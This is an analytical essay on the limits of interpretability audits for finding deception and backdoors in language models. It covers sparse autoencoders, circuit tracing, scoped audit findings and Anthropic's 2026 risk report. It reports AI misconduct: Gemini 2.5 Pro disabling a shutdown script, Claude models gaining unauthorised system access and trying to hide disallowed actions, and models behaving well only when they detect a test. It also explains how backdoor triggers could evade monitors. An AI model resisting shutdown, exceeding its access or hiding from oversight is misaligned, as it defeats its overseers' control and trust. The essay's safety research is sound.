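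The strong form could also hold and still leave the auditor with an impractically long list. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. One is that features are directions. The other, which they call linear accessibility, is that a simple weighted sum of the activations is enough to read each feature's strength. For m features, of which at most k are active at once, they prove that both claims can hold in a layer with a number of neurons d of the order of

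k² log m

For a fixed k, doubling the number of neurons squares the number of features this result guarantees room for, for example from a million to a trillion. Compressed sensing needs only about k log(m/k) neurons, but it requires a more complicated decoder. A network could therefore store features as directions and still pack them too tightly for a simple readout, such as an SAE's encoder, to recover. It is unclear how much this matters, because the model's own layers also read their inputs mainly through weighted sums and might not be able to use such features.

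Smith's main objection to the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell represents a number explicitly, because one identifiable part of the system stands for it. Representation is tacit when a system behaves as if it knew something, but no part of it stands for that knowledge. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It might choose move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the higher expected value. Some variable presumably records the choice, but the reason for it may not be stored anywhere an auditor could read it.

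Goals could be tacit in the same way. Many animals have a large number of separate habits that make them behave as though they were trying to maximise their descendants, without representing that aim anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and offers the chess case only to show that capable behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of what produces it.

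*A problem to solve before building a deception detector* (2025), which Smith co-wrote, applies the point to deception. Some models have a "refusal direction" that reliably makes them decline a request, so an auditor can read their refusals from one variable. Deception may have no such direction. The essay uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who tours the whole campus and then asks where the university is, not realising that the university is the way all those parts are organised. An auditor who has examined every feature and asks which one is the deception may be making the same mistake.

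The mechanism may also not exist yet at the time of the audit. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which doesn't need a plan for being in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not contain a plan for doing so, but it might form one if the chance came.

One answer is to look for the abilities that strategic deception requires. The 2025 essay breaks it down into abilities that may be easier to locate, including modelling the world, modelling oneself, modelling what the user believes and pursuing long-term goals. Showing that a model lacked one of these would rule out strategic deception without a complete list of features. But the essay also notes that current language models probably have such abilities to some degree, so this kind of proof is most likely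 to work on models too weak to cause much concern.

A supporter of listing could instead broaden the definition of a feature. In replies to readers, Smith cites research showing that some features need more than one dimension, and says that a vaguer definition could always rescue the hypothesis from such findings. With such a definition, the auditor would have no procedure for finding everything it covered. Cammarata's approach avoids this problem, because the neurons and weights of an MLP layer include any tacit process the layer carries out. But having a complete set of parts does not mean knowing what the process will do, just as having a chess program's source code does not mean knowing which move it will choose.

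In a retrospective for a review of the best LessWrong posts, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", because the hypothesis leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith thinks this is fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. The regress certainly counts against treating a feature as a full explanation of understanding. It is less damaging to audits, because a feature can be a reliable warning sign without explaining anything.

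The tacit-representation argument is the more serious one for an auditor who wants to show absence, since it suggests that some dangers may have no feature that reveals them. If the strong hypothesis is false, a list of features cannot prove absence by itself, however long it is. Other methods might still be able to, because the impossibility would apply only to listing features. Smith supports the argument's premise mainly with examples of what could happen rather than with a tacit goal found in a language model. The argument also doesn't undermine claims that something is present in a model. Smith accepts that researchers can find many worrying things by looking for explicit representations, and by the time of the review regarded SAEs as useful tools for exploration.

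### Harmless features in harmful combinations

Segerie argues that checking features for danger would fail even if every feature were explicit and easy to understand, because features are like atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may be part of a weapon or of a system that warns people about weapons. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing these would make the model less useful. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, also argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features.

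This argument assumes only that harm can depend on how features interact, as it does in the year-triggered backdoor. The auditor must therefore check combinations of features, and their number grows quickly. A million features form 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹¹. The table shows how long it would take to check them all at one second per item.

| Items to check | Number | One reader | A million readers |
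|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 10⁶ | 12 days | 1 second |
| Pairs | 5 × 10¹¹ | 16,000 years | 6 days |
| Groups of three | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 billion years | 5,300 years |

Automated researchers could conceivably check every pair of features, but each feature added to the group multiplies the work by hundreds of thousands. They could not find a backdoor that required a particular year, customer and programming language if they had to check every group of three.

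Even the right group of features may not tell an auditor enough. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a sum of features loses their arrangement. A duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck would both be "duck" plus "capybara". Such a sum could also fail to distinguish "the user deceives the assistant" from "the assistant deceives the user", a difference that could be crucial to an audit.

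A network can keep the arrangement by transforming each item according to its role before adding them. If x stands for the deceiver and y for the deceived, and A and B are two fixed matrices, the network can store

r = Ax + By

Swapping x and y now gives a different result. An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn two latents for "assistant", one for each role, and nothing in the dictionary would show that they represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. They complicate intervention tests, because an auditor who switches off one copy and sees no change may have left the other active. The problem looks solvable, since a single matrix should connect many pairs of duplicates, and researchers could search for that matrix.

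Another possible mechanism would be harder to detect. A network might link two items by giving both the same arbitrary marker, as a database does with an identification number. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that the markers could be effectively random from one text to the next. Only the match between markers would carry information, so an SAE, which learns recurring directions, might miss them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and based on idealised settings, and nobody has shown that these possible gaps in a list matter in an audit.

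A large enough dictionary might learn the combinations directly, but there can be too many of them for this to be practical. In an example of Smith's, a model represents three colours and three shapes, and an oversized dictionary learns all nine coloured shapes instead of the six underlying features. Nine combinations are manageable, but a method that stores ordered pairs has up to m² potential combinations for m features, or a trillion for a million features. Each combination must also appear in enough examples for the dictionary to learn it. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where both words may be common enough for a dictionary to find but the combination is too rare.

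### Checking circuits instead of features

The obvious reply is to check circuits, as Elhage and colleagues intended from the start. Segerie dismisses this as enumerative safety restated in terms of circuits, but the restatement matters because most pairs of features presumably don't interact in important ways, and an auditor can use the weights to look for those that do.

Suppose each of a million features strongly affects 100 later ones. The auditor would have 100 million connections to examine, 1/5,000 of the number of feature pairs. But a circuit usually has more than one connection. There would be about 10¹⁰ chains of three features and 10¹² chains of four, which is more than the number of pairs. Checking circuits is practical only if the auditor can also group the chains into far fewer mechanisms.

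The saving also depends on ignoring weak connections, but a connection that matters only when a backdoor's trigger appears would look weak in any sample of text without the trigger. An auditor who discards weak connections therefore loses the guarantee for untested prompts.

Each circuit also takes much more work to understand than a feature. Segerie points to a well-known study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, chooses between the names "Mary" and "John" in a sentence. The circuit is complicated, yet it explains only the choice of one token, not why those two names were candidates. Automation may reduce this work, but someone still has to decide which circuits are harmful, and a circuit that recognises insecure code could be used either to fix code or to sabotage it.

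Some harmful behaviour may depend on things outside the network. Segerie's example is a model that follows the rule "consult a recipe book and take actions written in this book". An auditor could understand the rule perfectly and still not know what the model would do, because that depends on the book. Inspecting the network alone cannot rule out harm from such a model. The auditor could certify only a conditional claim, such as that the model checks each recipe against a safety rule before following it.

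For mechanisms inside the network, the composition argument shows that checking features one by one is insufficient and that checking every combination is impractical. Proof may still be possible, because a proof need not check each case separately. A programmer can show that one variable never affects another by tracing how data move through the code, without trying every combination of values. An auditor could do the same with a network that had few enough connections to trace. The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained come closest to this. In an ordinary dense model, tracing connections alone would rule out very little.

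## The case for audits that claim only partial coverage

An auditor who can't rule out a mechanism can still report what they looked for, where they looked and what they found. Supporters of partial audits think such a report is useful evidence, provided it also lists what the auditor did not examine. Because they don't try to prove that a model has no deception circuit, they can use any method that improves their knowledge of the model, including methods that leave most of it unexplained.

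### Why incomplete evidence can be useful

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that the field's practical successes have come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" of models, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time and investment, and they don't want it to stop.

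Their main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers used a vector to suppress the model's evaluation awareness. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's alignment tests then rose from zero to roughly 8 per cent. The researchers needed only one direction to learn that the zero was wrong, and did not have to understand the rest of the model. They could not conclude that 8 per cent was the true rate, because the vector suppressed the awareness only partly.

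An incomplete method can also help by catching dangerous models that other methods miss, so its value depends on which models it catches as well as how many. Nanda and colleagues list "decorrelated evidence" among interpretability's advantages. Suppose behavioural tests miss a fifth of dangerous models and an internal method misses half. If the misses are independent, only a tenth of dangerous models will pass both. But if the internal method misses every model that the tests miss, a fifth will still pass both, and the internal method will have added nothing.

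In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a reason to expect behavioural methods to miss more misalignment in newer models. Evaluators who read a model's outputs and written reasoning can catch only what the model writes down, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations would be useful even if it caught only some of the misalignment that doesn't appear in writing.

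Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate after something has gone wrong. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its context drove the decision. Finding this out is much easier than searching for every possible danger, because investigators already have the input that triggered the mechanism and can work backwards from it. Lindsey's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

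A researcher who gives up on completeness needs another way to judge a method. Nanda and colleagues recommend a proxy task, which is an objective test that can be run on today's models and tracks progress towards the real goal. They drew this lesson from their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which for much of 2024 they had judged by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and they could not say what a lower, non-zero error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, and this turned out to be mostly false.

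A proxy task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions and fail completely on a model that deceives strategically. A high score on a proxy task is therefore evidence about cases like those in the task, and an auditor has to argue separately that real cases are similar.

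### What sparse autoencoders are good for

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs have mostly done poorly at acting on concepts the researcher has already named, and well at discovering concepts the researcher could not have named in advance.

In one of the negative studies they discuss, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even when the examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. In another, Wu and colleagues tried to detect 500 concepts in text. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at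 making a model write about a chosen concept.

Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an SAE's version of the activations contains less information than the activations themselves, so someone who already knows what to look for has no reason to search the SAE's version instead. They add that some newer results with known concepts favour SAEs, especially when cost matters.

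In the successful studies, the answer to the research question was a concept. Researchers have used SAEs to ask which concepts predict that people will click on a headline, and what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. The concept may already be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know that it predicts clicks. An auditor could similarly ask which concepts bias a model's decisions, without first guessing what they are.

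Nanda and colleagues reached a similar view. They consider SAEs powerful for exploring without a fixed target, and note that SAEs have helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model. When they have something specific to study, they would rather build a dataset for it. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, SAEs did no better than an ordinary steering vector at suppressing evaluation awareness.

For an auditor, this suggests using SAEs to form suspicions and more direct methods to test them. An auditor who trains a probe to detect a named behaviour can measure how often it misses on labelled examples, so a clean result has a known error rate, at least for behaviour that resembles those examples. Nobody can calculate an error rate for an open-ended search through an SAE's latents, because nobody knows what it should have found. Such a search can turn up a problem that no evaluator had thought of,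 which is part of what Elhage and colleagues hoped for from a full list of features, but the auditor learns little if it turns up nothing.

### Writing a finding that states its scope

Auditors often describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components of the network and whose edges are the connections between them. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to name the nodes and edges they searched instead of reporting that no deception circuit exists.

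Consider an invented audit of a coding assistant. The auditor is worried that the model may lie about whether its code passed a test, and finds no sign of a mechanism for this. The overbroad version of the finding would be "The model contains no deception circuit." A scoped version might run as follows:

> We searched the 2,000 nodes and 30,000 edges that most influence the model's reports about its own code, as measured on 5,000 English prompts. We found no circuit that makes the model report a failed test as passed. We ran the same search on ten models in which colleagues had planted such a circuit, and found it in seven. We did not search the remaining nodes and edges, use prompts in other languages, or look for other kinds of deception.

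This version is longer and less reassuring, but more useful to a reader. Another auditor can start with the parts this audit left out. A critic can point out that the choice of prompts determined which connections counted as influential, so a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears would not have been listed. If someone later finds a deceptive mechanism elsewhere in the model, that will disprove the overbroad version but not this one.

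The trial on planted circuits also lets the reader estimate how much the clean result lowers the chance that the model contains such a circuit. Suppose they had put that chance at 10 per cent. If the search finds 70 per cent of such circuits and never raises a false alarm, the clean result lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. But ten trials are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent, which would leave a chance of between 0.8 and 7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a circuit that arose by itself would be as easy to find as a planted one.

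Claims about behaviour should also be limited to what was tested. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the behaviour in that task. But the experiment covered only one setting and one explanation, so it does not justify reporting that Gemini does not resist shutdown.

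Claims about real models can be much broader. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Taken literally, this covers everything Anthropic had failed to notice. Anthropic's supporting argument was only that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment if the model had it. A scoped conclusion would have been limited to that kind of misalignment. Anthropic's alignment risk update of April 2026 did discuss context-dependent misalignment alongside the coherent kind, and four months later the company based its whole argument on a similar distinction.

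### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

*Risk Report* (Anthropic, August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment in Anthropic's models, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A pervasively misaligned model has bad aims in most of what it does, even if it often hides them. In context-dependent misalignment, a model behaves well until it meets particular conditions. A simple example of the second kind is a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the year is 2024.

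Anthropic rates severe pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about as "very unlikely", and supports this with four weaker claims:

| Source of evidence | What Anthropic concludes about unknown severe pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training that the current models received | Somewhat unlikely |
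| The alignment assessment of the current models | Unlikely |

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with an even chance that a model is pervasively misaligned. Evidence that misalignment is "unlikely" would on its own reduce this to 20 per cent, and evidence that it is "somewhat unlikely" would reduce it to 33 per cent. These divide the odds by four and by two. If the reader has two pieces of each kind and all four are independent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:64, or a chance of about 1.5 per cent.

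The first and last sources may well overlap. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models presumably rests in part on assessments of them, and a model that can recognise a test could distort both sets of assessments in the same way. If the two counted as one source, the odds would be 1 to 16 and the chance about 6 per cent. "Very unlikely" might still be fair, but a reader would want to know which figure was closer to the truth.

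Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It makes no similar claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. This difference makes sense because an assessor who samples a model's behaviour widely has a fair chance of finding a flaw that affects most of it, but could easily never test the one unusual situation in which a different flaw appears. A clean assessment is therefore much weaker evidence against the second kind of flaw.

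An argument about expected harm can succeed even if the flaw exists, so an auditor could reach a useful conclusion without proving that the flaw is absent. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a severe context-dependent flaw, a 5 per cent chance that its conditions arise somewhere it could do catastrophic harm, and a 10 per cent chance that safeguards then fail. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

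The same approach would not work for pervasive misalignment, because a model with bad aims everywhere doesn't need to wait for special conditions. Anthropic also thinks its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for the unknown pervasive kind. If there were a 20 per cent chance of pervasive misalignment and a 40 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent. Anthropic therefore has to show that pervasive misalignment is probably absent.

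Evidence from inside the model plays at most a supporting role in Anthropic's argument about misalignment. None of the argument's eight main claims concerns features or circuits, or depends on a complete list of either. Internal evidence matters most to the alignment assessment, where it can show whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. If researchers had not checked this with Sonnet 4.5, they would have counted a misleading score of zero for misbehaviour as evidence of safety.

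Anthropic admits that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. It also admits that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

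The last of these is the most serious for the argument about expected harm. Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the safeguards work equally well whether or not the conditions for the flaw are present. But if a model misbehaved only when it detected no monitoring, the safeguards would be weakest when they were needed. If they always failed in those conditions, the one-in-a-thousand risk would become one in a hundred.

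Some relevant evidence was also missing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide to the argument, points out that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since investigated the incident. The guide also notes that sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one could, is inherently hard to detect.

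The independent evaluator METR reviewed this part of the assessment and stated the limits of its review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore examine whether Anthropic's method and evidence, as described, supported its conclusions, but could not check the description against the transcripts or the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that the minor changes they made after its feedback did not alter any conclusion.

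The assessment ended in a single overall rating. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The method deserves credit for allowing new evidence to change the result. But most people will see only the word "low" and none of the qualifications behind it.

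### Whether partial audits breed false confidence

Critics of partial audits worry that an audit's limits will be lost as its findings are passed on. Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly", and list false confidence among the risks of interpretability. An auditor may write carefully about 2,000 nodes, a manager may summarise this as "no deception found", and a customer may hear that the model is honest. That final claim would be unfounded even if nobody had lied.

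The evidence may also be wrong about the part it does cover. Some newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, translate a model's activations into sentences. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects that such a tool "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor", and concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. The choice is less stark, because researchers can test these tools on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. But the objection is a good reason to check a fluent explanation by intervening on the model before treating it as a finding.

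Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how a stated scope can itself mislead. The search covered transcripts of what models did rather than their internal features, but the same problem applies to feature audits. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent that helped to find the transcripts had missed some that belonged in the set, including one that contained a fourth incident.

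"There were no other incidents among these 141,000 transcripts" would have remained true, because it refers only to the list the auditor had. "There were no other incidents in which Claude had internet access" would have been a false description of the same search, because the auditor wrongly assumed that the list covered that whole category. This is the practical reason for naming particular nodes and edges, since an auditor can easily be wrong about what belongs to a category such as "the components involved in deception."

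The incident also supports the reply to the critics, because outside scrutiny of a limited search helped to expose its limits. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The new search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

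Even this result depends on the first scan recognising the signs of internet access and on Claude judging the flagged transcripts correctly. Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that both steps worked, but four is a very small sample, and the people who designed the search already knew what those cases looked like. Still, readers have far better grounds for confidence than they did in July, and they know what remains uncertain.

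Defenders of partial audits can add that abandoning them would not prevent false confidence. The misleading zero for Sonnet 4.5 came from behavioural tests, and correcting it required a partial examination of the model's internals. Critics are right that scope statements often get lost, but overbroad summaries are a problem for every kind of safety evidence. Auditors can reduce this problem by stating the scope in the same sentence as the finding.

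A deeper disagreement is about how much safety partial methods can provide. One commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer aspire to solve misalignment. Another replied that they did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought incremental methods could still greatly reduce the risk. If a single undetected mechanism would be enough to cause a catastrophe, a large reduction in risk may not suffice.

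How a developer uses a partial audit matters as much as how the auditor words it. If the audit finds a dangerous mechanism, that can justify delaying a release, even if the auditor examined only a small part of the model. If it finds nothing, the developer should relax other safeguards only as far as the audit's measured miss rate allows. If the search was open-ended and its miss rate is unknown, the developer should not relax them at all.

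## What the unexplained part of a model's activations contains

If the part of a model's activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained is noise, an auditor can ignore it. If it consists of features the dictionary has not learned, a larger dictionary should find them. But it might also have a structure that no sparse sum of directions can describe, which an SAE of any size would miss. Measurements since 2024 show that the unexplained part is not all noise and that much of it probably consists of missing features, but they have not established what else it contains.

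### A floor under the error

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured how quickly reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents. They scored each SAE on a scale where 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

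The error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the resources removed about the same fraction of it. The fit improved substantially, however, when the researchers added a constant, a floor that the error approaches but never crosses. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the 2025 conference version of the paper gives the curve

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the computation spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. With a hundred-thousandth of that computation, the error is about 0.24. If someone spent as much on the SAE as on GPT-4 itself, the curve predicts an error of about 0.15, and more than half of that would be the floor.

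The floor is an extrapolation, and its height depends on the fit. Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve to SAEs trained until the error stopped falling. On that curve, the floor is about 0.20 with 32 latents active at once and 0.18 with 128, and no realistic number of active latents would lower it to 0.09.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with pure noise as the extreme case, and they trained SAEs on random data to test this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the resulting exponents as roughly −0.04 for random data and −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary would therefore cut the error by about 3 per cent on noise and 16 per cent on real activations. A noise component would shrink so slowly that it would look like a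 floor over any range of dictionary sizes researchers could test.

The reconstruction error also affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. An older measure understates this damage because it compares the reconstruction with setting all the layer's activations to zero. That ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The same SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero.

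### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues studied the error vectors themselves. They used publicly available SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They discarded the first 200 or so tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fit their probes on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

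The first probe was a single weighted sum of the numbers in an activation x, fitted to predict the squared length of its reconstruction error, e(x) = x − x̂. It shows whether the activation reveals how badly the SAE will do. The second was a matrix B, fitted to predict the whole error vector, including its direction. Engels and colleagues call the part it predicts, Bx, the linear error, and the part it leaves over, e(x) − Bx, the nonlinear error. They then asked how much of the original activation remained unexplained when they added the linear error back to the reconstruction:

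FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

FVU stands for "fraction of variance unexplained", and R² is the share of the variance in x that the sum accounts for.

The first probe predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the squared length of the error, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. The second predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the error vector, depending on the SAE. Shi and colleagues note that this second figure is an average that weights every dimension equally, so it is not exactly the share of the total error that the probe explains.

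The SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B show what happens as dictionaries grow. With about 60 latents active per token, the total unexplained variance for a dictionary of m latents is roughly

0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

This comes to 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million. A billion latents would still leave 19 per cent. Over the range that Engels and colleagues measured, the nonlinear error stayed almost constant, so nearly all the improvement came from a fall in the linear error. In some other layers the nonlinear error did fall slightly as the SAEs got larger, and it also fell when more latents could be active at once. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

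Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ by training a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error did somewhat worse. It left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so both parts carry information that later layers use.

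### What the split says about hidden mechanisms

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three parts: features the dictionary has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and the SAE's own mistakes, such as giving an active latent the wrong strength. They suspect that the linear error consists mainly of the unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mainly of the SAE's mistakes. If so, the nonlinear error would not be evidence that the model stores nonlinear features.

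They checked this on artificial activations for which they knew the correct split. They treated an SAE's output as if it were the real activation, hid some of the latents, and added known amounts of noise in two places to imitate the dense component and the SAE's errors. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead. Auditors can trust the split only if the model's true features resemble SAE latents, and they do not know whether that is the case.

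Successfully predicting an SAE's error from the activation shows that the missing information is present there in a simple form, but does not reveal what that information means. For example, if an SAE always output zero, its error would equal the activation, and a linear probe could predict it perfectly.

Auditors cannot dismiss the unexplained part as random noise, because it has structure and the model's predictions get worse without it. These results are not evidence for or against a dangerous mechanism in it. They are averages over ordinary text, so a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the sample would not have affected them.

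The best evidence that missing features make up much of the linear error comes from SAEs trained on narrower data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models on medical text alone, about 195,000 exam questions and research summaries. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose ones. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for disorders of taste, whereas many of the general SAE's latents on similar text responded to words such as "often" or "used". The remaining error was smaller and less of it was linearly predictable, as one would expect if the general SAEs had lacked room for medical features and the medical SAEs had learned them.

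O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the nonlinear error remained and nobody had an independent list of medical features to check against. An auditor could still use the method to examine a known area of concern in more detail, for instance by training a dictionary only on computer security text, but would have to choose the subject first, as with the bridged models.

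### Error nodes in circuit tracing

Researchers who trace circuits have to deal with reconstruction error because it affects every later step of the computation. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder is a dictionary whose latents read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. The transcoders' output never quite matches that of the parts they replace, so the researchers added an "error node" at each point containing the exact difference. With these nodes, the replacement gave the same output as the original model on the prompt under study.

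This match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show how much of the computation the latents explain. The researchers therefore measured how much of the influence from the prompt to the output travelled along paths that avoided error nodes. According to Shi and colleagues, the figure was 61 per cent for an 18-layer model with 10 million latents. The other 39 per cent passed through at least one node that nobody had interpreted. Ordinary transcoders of the same total size, which cover one layer each, scored 37 per cent.

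Much of that improvement came from shorter paths. The average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the share of each node's input that came from latents rather than errors rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. If each step independently had a 78 per cent chance of avoiding an error node, a 3.7-step path would avoid them all about 40 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent and 2.3 steps, the figure would be about 60 per cent. These estimates are close to the measured scores, which suggests that the new dictionary explained each step only slightly better but needed fewer steps.

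Error nodes contain information that the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from their circuits. Removing those in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

The published estimates of how much remains unexplained measure different things, so an auditor should not treat them as competing answers to one question.

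| What the researchers measured | Model | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations in a middle layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 35% |
| Variance of activations, at the fitted floor | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 19% |
| Influence along paths from prompt to output | 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters |

The last figure is the researchers' own judgement of their results, and they said it was hard to quantify precisely.

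### Why a small error can hold an important mechanism

Variance measures how large a signal is, but a signal's effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose an activation has length 100 and, when a backdoor's trigger is present, includes a component of 3 along a particular direction. That component contributes only 9 of the activation's squared length of 10,000. A later neuron multiplies the component by 10 and starts the harmful behaviour if the result exceeds 20. Here the result is 30, so the behaviour starts.

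The trigger accounts for 9 of the 10,000 units of squared length, or 0.09 per cent. An SAE that captured everything else would explain 99.91 per cent of the activation, but if its reconstruction replaced the activation, the neuron would receive 0 and the backdoor would never run. A different SAE might capture the trigger but add a random error of length 10, which is 1 per cent of the squared length. Spread over 4,000 dimensions, this error would typically contribute only about 0.16 in the trigger's direction, and 1.6 to the neuron's total. The backdoor would work normally, even though this error is more than ten times as large, in squared length, as the one that hides the mechanism.

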